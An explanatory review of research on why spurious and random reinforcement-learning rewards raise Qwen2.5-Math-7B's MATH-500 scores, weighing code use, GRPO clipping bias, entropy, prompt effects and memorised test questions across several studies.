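The first version of the paper gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code as 28.0% in the text and 35.0% in a table. Only 28.0% fits the overall score, since 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4. The 35.0% may be a copying error, since it is also the percentage of responses without code.

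ToRL left open whether its starting rate of 40% came from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code for 65% of MATH-500 questions without being asked to. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because ToRL measured its rate on different problems, but the prompt was clearly not the only reason the model wrote code.

At 7B, the general model wrote code more often than the mathematics model, but was right far less often when it did. At 1.5B, the general model wrote no code, while the mathematics model wrote it more than half the time. The extra mathematical training therefore seems to have made code more accurate at 7B and more common at 1.5B. However, only the mathematics models received a system prompt, which could account for some of the difference.

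Finding no code in 500 responses does not rule out a true rate of about half a percent, which would mean about five code responses in each training step. The count also comes from only one prompt. ZeroTIR got the same general 1.5B model to write code frequently with an interpreter.

The slopes are rough for two more reasons. First, the rule concerns code and prose on the same question, whereas these accuracies come from whichever questions the model answered each way. If it uses prose for harder problems, the comparison makes code look better than it is. Second, some groups are tiny. OLMo2-7B-SFT answered only ten questions without code and got four right.

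### What training did to the code

The rule predicts that, with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B will write more code and Qwen2.5-7B will write less. Both predictions hold at first. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rate of code use rose from 65% to around 90% within about 15 steps under every reward except the random one. With random rewards, it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%.

Under correct rewards, however, the code then declined. A comparison of the same 500 questions before training and after 150 steps shows how far the rewards had diverged by then:

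| Reward | Responses with code after 150 steps | Share of the improvement from questions that switched from prose to code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 47% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 72% | 50% |
| Incorrect answer | 86% | 59% |
| Random | 82% | 82% |
| Format | 93% | 75% |

The model trained on correct answers used code less after training than before. The rule can explain this if the success rates changed during training. By step 150, the model was right on 216 of the 263 questions it answered in prose (82%) and 175 of the 237 it answered with code (74%). Code had been the better option at the start, but training improved the prose answers, so the slope probably changed sign. Shao and colleagues also attribute the drop in code use to this improvement, and take the drop as a sign that correct rewards taught the model something real.

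ToRL's model, which had an interpreter, still wrote code in 80% of its responses after 100 steps of training with a correctness reward. The two projects differ in several other ways, but the contrast suggests that a correctness reward sustains heavy use of code when the code runs, and may not when the model has to predict the output itself. An early rise in code use is also poor evidence of what a model is learning from the reward, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed one under every reward that Shao and colleagues tried.

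Qwen2.5-7B wrote less code after training with correct, majority-vote or incorrect rewards. In the runs that changed its strategy, its score rose by an average of 30.6 points, and 93.9% of that gain came from questions where it switched from code to prose. OLMo2-7B-SFT also moved away from code with correct and majority-vote rewards, but not with incorrect ones. Its starting slope is only a twentieth of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's because it rarely used prose at first, but the slope steepens as prose becomes more common. The models that wrote no code did not meaningfully change strategy, as the rule predicts.

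#### How much of the improvement came from switching?

Averaged over the five rewards, questions where the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58.3% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement and 78.7% of the 1.5B version's. Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes simply from bringing out the right strategy.

These percentages can overstate the effect of code because they include all the improvement on questions where the model switched from prose to code, and accuracy also rose a lot on questions where it didn't switch. Under random rewards, accuracy rose by 45 points on the 142 questions that went from prose to code and by 48 points on the 33 that stayed in prose. The second group is small and started with higher accuracy, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, something other than the switch to code was improving the model's prose answers as its use of code increased.

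Code's estimated contribution is much smaller under another calculation. If random rewards had only changed how often the model wrote code, from 65% to 82%, and accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, the score would have risen by 0.17 × 32.9, or 5.6 points, about a third of the actual 15.6. This probably understates the effect if the questions on which the model switched to code were unusually well suited to it. Observing the model before and after training isn't enough to determine the true contribution, which could lie between the two estimates or outside them.

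### Forcing the model to use code, or not to

Shao and colleagues therefore intervened directly. In the simplest test, which involved no training, they made each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | MATH-500 score with the Python opening | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
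| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

This is good evidence that code helps the mathematics models and hurts most of the others. It also shows why writing more code only helps a model that can predict what its programs would output. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct can follow an instruction to use Python, but its score fell by more than half when it did.

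The sentence did more than change how often the models wrote code. If that had been its only effect, Qwen2.5-7B should have fallen to about 39.9%, its usual accuracy with code, but it fell to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B should have risen to 60.9%, but it rose to 64.4%. Forced programs may differ from the ones a model writes unprompted, and an unfamiliar opening can disrupt a model's output in other ways.

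The general Qwen2.5-1.5B is the odd case because it never wrote code by itself but improved when told to use code. Shao and colleagues suspect it is better at code reasoning than the 7B version, but say they don't know why. Its starting score was only 3.0%, so it may also have been failing to give readable answers, in which case any prompt that changed how it responded might have helped.

#### Rewarding code

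The second intervention gave a reward of 1 to any response containing "python", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 20 training steps, over 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained code. Both mathematics models improved at least as much as they had with the forced opening, and the other models improved little.

This supports the idea that writing code helps raise the score, particularly because the score rose so soon after the model began writing more code. But the Python reward is itself spurious, and random rewards had already raised scores, so part of the gain could have come from the same mechanism.

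#### Forbidding code

The third intervention combined an existing reward with a ban on code. A response earned the reward only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python".

With code banned, format rewards no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This is the paper's strongest evidence that code explains the gain from a spurious reward, at least for format rewards. But the model's prose answers had originally been right only 28% of the time, so they must have become more accurate if its score stayed anywhere near the original 49.4%.

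Incorrect rewards worked just as well on MATH-500 with the ban on code as without it, though they helped less on AMC and AIME. Correct rewards also still worked. So the model didn't need code for most of its gains on MATH-500, including those from incorrect rewards.

The ban helped models that were bad at code. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse when trained with format or incorrect rewards alone, but with the ban added it gained 8.9 points on format rewards and 5.5 on incorrect rewards. This fits the opening table, where the model's few prose answers were more accurate than its programs. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the ban.

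Shao and colleagues report no run that combined the random reward with the ban on code. Such a reward would no longer be random, because only responses in prose could receive it. Their most surprising result was therefore never directly tested for whether it depends on code. Wu and colleagues' 16.7-point improvement on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that it doesn't always. That model is less accurate when it uses code, so more code could hardly have produced the gain, although a shift towards prose could have.

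### Repetition, format and prompts

Qwen2.5-Math also tends to get stuck repeating itself, more than Llama and OLMo2 do, which affects its score. Its responses with code often avoid this problem, so some of code's apparent advantage could come from less repetition.

To test this, Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any response in which no string appeared more than ten times. The reward did not depend on whether a response used code or was correct. Both Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 and AMC, while the other models changed little or got worse. Less repetition is therefore a second behaviour that training can easily bring out, and it could explain why prose answers improved alongside code. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* describes code reasoning as one such behaviour and a case study, and these experiments don't support a much stronger claim.

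Formatting may account for more. With the default prompt, only 78.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained an answer that the checking program could read. If the rest had contained readable answers that were correct at the same rate, the score would have been 62.6%, which is 13 points higher with no improvement in reasoning. Format rewards had added a similar amount, 13.8 points, by step 300. The assumption is generous, though, because a response that never reaches a readable answer has often gone wrong in other ways.

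Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this criticism more broadly. They compared the starting scores reported in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures and standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were far too low. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could have produced much of the reported improvement without training.

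Shao and colleagues' own tests show how much the prompt matters. These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning:

| Prompt | Score | Readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From *Sober Reasoning*, an evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
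| A paragraph of Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

Spurious Rewards reports that the best prompt was meaningless dummy Latin from a LaTeX command, which scored 19.4 points higher than the default prompt. Other placeholder texts didn't always help. Readable answers can't explain the whole difference, because the prompt that produced them most often ranked only third.

Training on random rewards brought the model to 70.8% with the default prompt, only two points above its untrained score with the Latin text. Training on correct rewards brought it to 78.5%.

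## How can a random reward change a model's behaviour?

Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points and made it write code in almost every response. A random reward carries no information about code or correctness, so the cause must lie in the training algorithm, the model's existing tendencies or chance. There is fair evidence that clipping, GRPO's limit on each update, makes a model's already likely responses even more likely. Researchers dispute whether this explains the higher scores.

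### Why the rewards should cancel out

If the coin rewards the first and last of four responses to one question, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. With a fair coin, the opposite flips are just as likely, and they give −1, +1, +1 and −1. Every set of flips has an opposite like this, so each response's advantage averages zero, whatever the response contains. The average is also zero with a biased coin, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero and every response has the same chance of being rewarded.

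The advantages also cancel when most of the rewarded answers happen to be right. If 12 of 16 responses are right and the coin rewards eight, on average six of the right responses get an advantage of +1 and the other six get −1. The same arithmetic applies to responses with code.

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, simulated GRPO on problems represented only by the probability that the model's most common answer is correct. Random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The simulations contain no language model, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't explain Qwen's behaviour.

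The updates from a random reward are zero on average, but individual updates are still noisy. In any one group, one kind of response usually gets slightly more reward by chance, and the update makes that kind more likely. Over many steps, these chance updates form a random walk, which could change a model a lot in a single run but can't explain why repeated runs move in the same direction.

### How clipping could favour common behaviour

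GRPO samples a batch of responses and then updates the model several times on parts of that batch. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses per step and used 128 at a time, which makes eight updates. After the first update, the model is no longer exactly the one that wrote the responses. For each token, the algorithm therefore computes a ratio:

ρ = the token's probability now / its probability when the model sampled it

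It then maximises this quantity, where A is the response's advantage:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Shao and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2. In a rewarded response, training stops pushing a token's probability up once its ratio passes 1.2, and in a penalised response, it stops pushing the probability down once the ratio falls below 0.8.

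With random rewards, the upward and downward updates to a token's probability cancel on average while the ratio of its new to old probability is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward updates, so the average update lowers the probability. Below 0.8, clipping removes the downward updates, so the average update raises it. Clipping therefore tends to move a token's probability back toward its old value when it has changed by more than 20% within a batch.

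How much clipping constrains a token depends on the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches the cap at 0.024. One that starts at 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, but a probability can't exceed 1, so clipping never holds that token down. It can still lift the token if its probability falls below 0.68. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many updates, probability moves towards what the model already preferred. The DAPO paper had argued something similar about training with correct rewards. In a passage quoted by Interconnects, it says that the cap holds back unlikely "exploration" tokens, and it proposes a modification called Clip-Higher.

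The example works best for tokens that are almost certain, because the cap is out of reach only for tokens with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83. If a model has a 0.65 probability of starting a program at some point in a response, the cap is 0.78, which training can reach. This asymmetry may therefore reinforce the choice between code and prose less than it reinforces the predictable symbols inside a program. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of all tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it, but they did not report this average separately for the tokens where a response switches to code.

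### What happens without clipping

Shao and colleagues removed clipping from random-reward training in three ways:

- They deleted the limit from the software and kept eight updates per batch.
- They used all 1,024 responses in a single update.
- They sampled only 128 responses per step, again with a single update.

With a single update per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies.

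None of the three alternatives matched the standard run's rise in code use and accuracy in 650 steps. The researchers also repeated the experiment with different random seeds, which change the sampled responses and the coin flips. Runs with clipping improved consistently. Runs with clipping removed did not improve meaningfully on average, but they varied widely and some reached high accuracy. Runs with one update per batch varied little.

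The last two methods also reduce the amount of training. They make 650 updates in 650 steps, while a standard run makes that many in about 81. They should therefore be compared with the first 81 steps of the standard run, when much of its improvement had presumably not yet happened. Removing the clipping limit is a cleaner test. The average result of that test supports the clipping explanation, but the lucky runs show that scores can also rise without clipping.

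Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with clipping. They varied the probability of a reward and found gains of 15 to 20 points at 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 questions in a step has any rewarded response, and the other questions have no effect. Clipping can apply only after an earlier update in the same step has moved the model, so it should have had few chances to apply. The optimiser may carry some movement over from earlier steps, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

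Shao and colleagues have nevertheless become more confident about the cause. They left the exact mechanism to future work in their June 2025 abstract, but they present clipping bias as the explanation in the February 2026 revision.

### Algorithms that ignore random rewards

In a 2025 post, *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One, RLOO, compares each reward with the mean of the other rewards in the group, without clipping or dividing by the standard deviation. Another, REBEL, adjusts the relative probability of two responses to match the difference in their rewards. Both left accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones.

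Random rewards changed accuracy considerably under both GRPO and PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, but the direction was inconsistent. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

The researchers then tested the algorithms without language, on a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, did not. This is the clearest evidence that GRPO can strengthen an existing preference even when the reward does not favour it, because the task has no reasoning to improve and no test answers to remember.

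Oertell and colleagues attribute the change to heuristics, meaning practical adjustments such as clipping and normalisation that make an algorithm depart from the true gradient. Clipping seems the likelier cause, since random advantages still average zero after division by the standard deviation. But strengthening a preference raises accuracy only if the preferred behaviour is more accurate. That isn't guaranteed, since GRPO made the model worse on one seed.

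### Is the clipping effect large enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenge the clipping explanation most directly in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They split the quantity that GRPO maximises into an unclipped part and the correction that clipping makes to it. They prove that, with typical settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the unclipped part is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

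That conclusion is stronger than the bound supports, because the bound covers only sizes, not signs. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is large but points in a different direction each time, so it mostly cancels. A smaller push that always points the same way adds up. Noise of size 1 grows to roughly √n after n updates, while a steady push of 1/17 grows to n/17, which is larger after about 290 updates, or 36 steps of Shao and colleagues' training. The bound doesn't show whether the steady part of the correction is near 1/17 or so far below it that it would not matter.

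Chen and colleagues also found that clipping affected about one token in a thousand for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and never more than two in a thousand. Where clipping occurs matters as well as how often, because just one or two tokens may determine whether a response uses code or prose.

Their experiments are a more serious problem for the clipping explanation. They repeated random-reward training many times with Shao and colleagues' main settings. Clipping sometimes lowered accuracy, and removing it often led to improvement. They then ran training six times at each of two tighter clipping limits, ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones ended near 70% whatever the limit.

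That ceiling is close to the untrained model's score with the placeholder Latin prompt. Shao and colleagues also found that three prompts with different scores before training led to similar scores after it. So random-reward training may mostly undo the effects of a poor starting set-up. That would explain why many different disturbances help this model, but not why clipped runs improve more consistently than unclipped ones.

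### Clipping and entropy

Chen and colleagues think clipping mainly affects entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it nearly always gives the same one. In their random-reward runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

They also derived how random rewards change entropy in one unclipped update. With two options, entropy falls on average if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.82, and rises if that probability is higher. They applied the same measure to 500 training questions, sampling 64 responses to each. On 358 of them, the model's output distribution was skewed enough for entropy to rise.

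Both groups therefore find that clipping concentrates the model's output, but they disagree about whether this improves accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' runs on past AIME problems, which are harder than the usual training set, clipping reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's entropy while its accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. In one run without clipping, accuracy and entropy both rose. Concentration helps if the model's most likely responses are mostly correct, which is often not the case on hard problems.

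Clipping also keeps training stable. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on responses from DeepSeek-R1, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards. But around step 150, its updates became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

If neither clipping nor entropy accounts for the gains, something else must decide which models benefit. Chen and colleagues propose a reward-misalignment model, which measures how much useful signal random rewards destroy. Take a group of G responses, of which n are right. With correct rewards, subtracting the group's mean leaves each right response with 1 − n/G, so together they get n(1 − n/G). With random rewards, their total varies with the flips and averages zero. The researchers call the shortfall "damage":

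average damage = n(G − n) / G

variance of damage = n(G − n) / 4G

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Right responses | Average damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 14 | 1.75 | 0.66 |

They separate two kinds of mistake, rewarding a wrong response and failing to reward a right one. When most responses are right, more of the damage comes from unrewarded right responses, and the share from rewarded wrong responses keeps shrinking as accuracy rises. They predict that random rewards harm stronger models less, and that these models have steadier training curves and are more likely to improve.

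The formula helps explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why they would improve one, because nothing in it raises accuracy. The average damage equals the total that right responses would have received from correct rewards, so on average random rewards destroy the whole signal. A strong model suffers little damage because it had little left to learn from the question. The formula is also symmetrical, so a model with four right responses out of 16 suffers the same average damage as one with 12. Greater strength therefore reduces damage only among models that are right more than half the time.

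The experiments broadly follow the predicted pattern. With clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On past AIME problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, improved steadily at first.

So random rewards can also produce gains in models other than Qwen2.5-Math. But both of the stronger models had extensive post-training for reasoning, so we can't infer from them what happens with base models. Shao and colleagues saw no such gains in the ordinary Llama models they tested. The stronger models' responses were also limited to 8,192 tokens. Models trained to reason at length can reach the limit before answering, so some of the improvement may have come from finishing more responses.

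### Why the studies disagree

The three groups used different training settings. Those for Oertell and colleagues come from Chen and colleagues' comparison.

| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR, past AIME problems |
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
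| Clipping | ε = 0.2 or none | GRPO and PPO, against RLOO and REBEL | ε = 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 or none |
| Models given random rewards | Qwen2.5, Llama, OLMo2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, QwQ-32B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping | Consistent gains | Up with one seed, down with another | Some runs improve, others don't |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping | No average gain, some large ones | Flat | Often improves |

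Oertell and colleagues also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Their lower learning rate made each update smaller, which could have kept RLOO and REBEL flat for longer. The lower rate can't explain why GRPO moved in both directions.

Chen and colleagues' settings are much closer to Shao and colleagues', so their disagreement is more puzzling. Chen and colleagues point to the prompt, saying that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the answer in a box. But Shao and colleagues say they used Alibaba's default prompt, which contains that instruction. Unless one of these descriptions is wrong, the prompt is a less likely explanation than chance. Both groups saw large differences between unclipped runs, and a handful of such runs can easily give a misleading average.

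*Checking the Checkers* summarises further evidence from studies of partly wrong rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues trained models without clipping on rewards that contained random errors, and found that restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards for a share of the questions. The model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, but it learned nothing with 50% reversed, when the reward no longer favoured right answers overall. Clipping can apparently help a model cope with random errors in the reward, but PPO's clipping wasn't enough to improve this model when the reward didn't favour right answers.

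### What each explanation predicts about code

If clipping bias is the cause, random rewards should consistently make code more common across seeds when the model already favours it. Shao and colleagues' comparison supports this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose code use rose with clipping and didn't show the same rise without it. The general Qwen2.5-7B also usually answers with code, although its code answers are less accurate. Correct rewards reduced its use of code but random rewards did not, which is consistent with an algorithm that preserves common behaviour whether or not it helps.

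Clipping can't strengthen code writing in a model that never writes code. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) similarly find that reinforcement learning in a simplified environment succeeds only if the base model already assigns enough probability to the desired behaviour. Their result supports the importance of the prior but doesn't show that clipping is the mechanism.

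Random rewards moved Qwen2.5-Math-7B to code on most of the MATH-500 questions that it had first answered in prose, which the simple version of clipping bias does not fully explain. If clipping only strengthened the more likely choice on each question, many of these answers should have stayed in prose. Training on questions where code was already dominant may have made code more likely on other questions too, since all questions share the same parameters. Or code may already have been the more likely choice on many of the switched questions, and the single response sampled before training happened to be in prose. Sampling each question many times before training would distinguish these explanations.

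If the changes were a pure random walk, code would become more common in some runs and less common in others. The entropy account predicts that clipped runs will settle on whatever the model already does most. For code, this matches the prediction from clipping bias, and the two accounts differ only on whether accuracy should rise as a result. Reward misalignment makes no direct prediction about code, because it distinguishes only between right and wrong responses. Chen and colleagues tracked accuracy and entropy but not code, so their results don't show whether code also became more common in the unclipped runs that improved.

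A sharper test would start the same model using code in fewer than half of its responses, for example by changing the prompt. Clipping bias should then make code rarer, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B is more accurate when it uses code. Rewarding correct answers should at first make code more common.

ToRL's first run is close to this situation. Its model initially used code in 40% of responses and reached 80% when trained with correct rewards. Clipping bias alone would more likely have favoured prose, at least if the model started with code at about that 40% rate on most questions. The reward, and programs that actually ran, therefore probably explain more of this rise than of the rise under random rewards.

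## How much of the gain is remembered test answers?

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Math on web documents and code repositories, which may have included answers to the MATH-500 test. The test draws on MATH questions that have been public, with worked solutions, since 2021. If the model memorized some of those answers, training on random rewards could raise its score by making the answers easier to retrieve. There is strong evidence of such contamination, and it probably explains much of the gain on older tests, but it explains the model's increased use of code less well.

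A benchmark score can't distinguish remembered answers from a habit of reasoning in code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), a model may answer 3√13 because it remembers the answer or because writing a program helps it organise the calculation. Both depend on earlier training, so spurious rewards could bring out either one but would do nothing for models whose training data never supplied it. The difference matters for tool use because only the code habit can help with new questions, and only that habit becomes more useful with an interpreter.

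There is also a middle case, in which the model remembers a method rather than an answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in benchmark questions changed. It could do this with a remembered method, but not with remembered answers, which would be wrong for the new numbers.

### Completing half-finished questions

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tested whether models had memorized questions by cutting off the end of each one and letting the model continue. One prompt was "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question, about divisors.

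Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Alibaba's extra mathematical training therefore seems to have greatly increased the model's exposure to these questions. Qwen3-14B-Base, from the next generation, still completed 43.6% of the questions word for word.

The researchers also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

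| Test | Rest of question reproduced from first 60% | Right answer, full question | Right answer, first 60% | Right answer, first 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 41.2% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 53.0% | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| AIME24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME25 | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 14.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

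The two AIME rows give the clearest evidence. On the 2024 exam, the model got four of 30 questions right whether it saw the whole question or only the first 40%. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than the model, it got five right from full questions and none from the first 60%. This difference is hard to explain unless the model remembered some of the 2024 questions.

The test is more direct evidence that the model remembers questions than that it remembers answers, because a model that reconstructs a question can then solve it. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 and solved those questions at its usual rate of 72.2%, it would have got about 39% right, but it got 53.6%. The difference could come from stored answers, from reconstructions that were close but not exact, or from the remembered questions being easier than average.

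Llama3.1-8B is a poor comparison because it scored only 1.6% on the full questions and 2.4% on the same truncated ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison, since its score fell from 43.6% to 15.0%. It kept about a third of its accuracy without the last 40% of the question, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters. A third is still a lot for a model that shows little sign of contamination, so some questions must be guessable or give the essential information early.

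### Problems that nobody could have memorised

To get a test that could not have leaked, the researchers generated arithmetic problems at random and called the set RandomCalculation. They began with integers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build a problem with a given number of steps, the program joins two shorter expressions with a random choice of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The researchers made 1,000 problems at each length from one to 20 steps. A five-step example is

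45² − (94/6) ÷ ((76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

which equals 8586.00036544592.

A model almost never gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would have given it almost nothing to learn from. For an answer a and a true value b, the "correct" reward was instead

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid division by zero. In the example above, an answer that is off by 0.1 earns about 0.95, and one that is off by 10 earns just under 0.5.

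The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five or ten steps and tested it on the other 300 of the same length. With correct rewards, it improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards had worked on MATH-500 because of contamination, not because Qwen is good at mathematics.

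These results fit the contamination account, but they would also fit if the gain had come from writing code. A program for one of these problems just restates the expression in Python, and the model still has to guess the output, so writing more code probably wouldn't help much. The paper doesn't report how often the model wrote code. Ten-step arithmetic is also hard for this model, so the experiment doesn't rule out that spurious rewards help where a model is already competent. A better test would use new problems of about the same type and difficulty as MATH-500.

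*Reasoning or Memorization?* also rejects the code explanation on other grounds. The researchers compared responses before and after training using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on RandomCalculation. They take the high overlap as a sign that the model was retrieving stored answers, not changing how it reasoned. But one wrong digit early in a long calculation changes all the numbers that follow, so overlap on RandomCalculation would be low even if the reasoning stayed the same. And with an average of 0.60, many MATH-500 responses could still have changed substantially. In Shao and colleagues' random-reward run, about 40% of them switched between code and prose.

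Some of the code Qwen writes may also be memorized. Some of its answers to truncated questions contained valid Python that was never executed. If the model learned from web pages that gave solutions as programs, recalling a solution would also mean writing code.

### Looking for stored answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for retrieval of remembered answers in the internal computations of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with versions trained on spurious rewards, mainly a reward for incorrect answers.

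The first evidence comes from perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. During training, the correct answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to Qwen, while the full text became less so. In Llama and OLMo2 models, both became less predictable. The answer's perplexity is measured given only the question, with no working in between, so Qwen's result points to memory more than to better reasoning.

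Yan and colleagues then looked for the layers responsible. In one test, they copied internal activations from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and checked whether this recovered the right answers. Copying from the MLP blocks, which researchers often describe as a model's store of facts, worked much better than copying from the attention blocks. Recovery stayed high up to layer 20 of the model's 28 and dropped sharply at layer 21. Other measurements also pointed to layers 18 to 20 as the place where retrieval starts. They think layers 21 and 22 adapt the signal for the rest of the network.

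The interventions are better evidence, because they change the model and observe the effect. These are the accuracies on MATH-500 questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards:

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained | 98% |
| Trained, with original MLP weights in layers 18–20 | 86% |
| Trained, with original MLP weights in layers 21–22 | 92% |
| Original | 78% |

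Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 points of the trained model's 20-point gain over the original. On LiveMathBench, which is too new to have leaked, accuracy on the corresponding questions stayed at 70% in every version.

The 78% is surprising because the researchers chose questions that the original model got wrong. Many of those errors must have depended on the sampling or the test set-up. A more basic problem with this choice is that Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. That group would also include questions that improved because the model switched to code or finally put its answer in a box.

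Yan and colleagues classed MinervaMath, a set of older science and mathematics questions, as contaminated. Restoring layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on it from 88% to 72%, a bigger drop than on MATH-500. Yet the truncated-question test showed almost no memorization of MinervaMath. Either the model memorized those questions in a way the test doesn't detect, or these layers do more than retrieve stored answers.

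Yan and colleagues also changed the strength of individual neurons. Weakening ten selected neurons in layer 18 lowered accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. This is weak evidence of memorisation because the selection favoured neurons that promote the correct answer's tokens, so strengthening them could help whether or not the answer came from memory. Accuracy also varied by more than 20 points across all the layers and strengths they tried, with no clear pattern.

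In their last, more selective experiment, the researchers halved the strength of 50 neurons in layer 19 only when a detector judged that a question looked leaked. The detector fired on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that training had turned from wrong to right, and the change made 19 of those 128 answers wrong again. It fired on none of the AIME25 or LiveMathBench questions. The trained model therefore seems to handle part of MATH-500 differently from the other two benchmarks, and at least some of the gain depends on that difference.

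### Gains that stored answers can't explain

Spurious rewards also somewhat improve results on questions too new to have leaked, with small gains on AIME25. Yan and colleagues saw a small gain on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions under correct, incorrect and random rewards. They suggest that it had learned to present its solutions better. Llama's gain on reasoning puzzles in Wu and colleagues' random-reward experiment is harder to dismiss, because they found no sign that it had memorised the puzzles.

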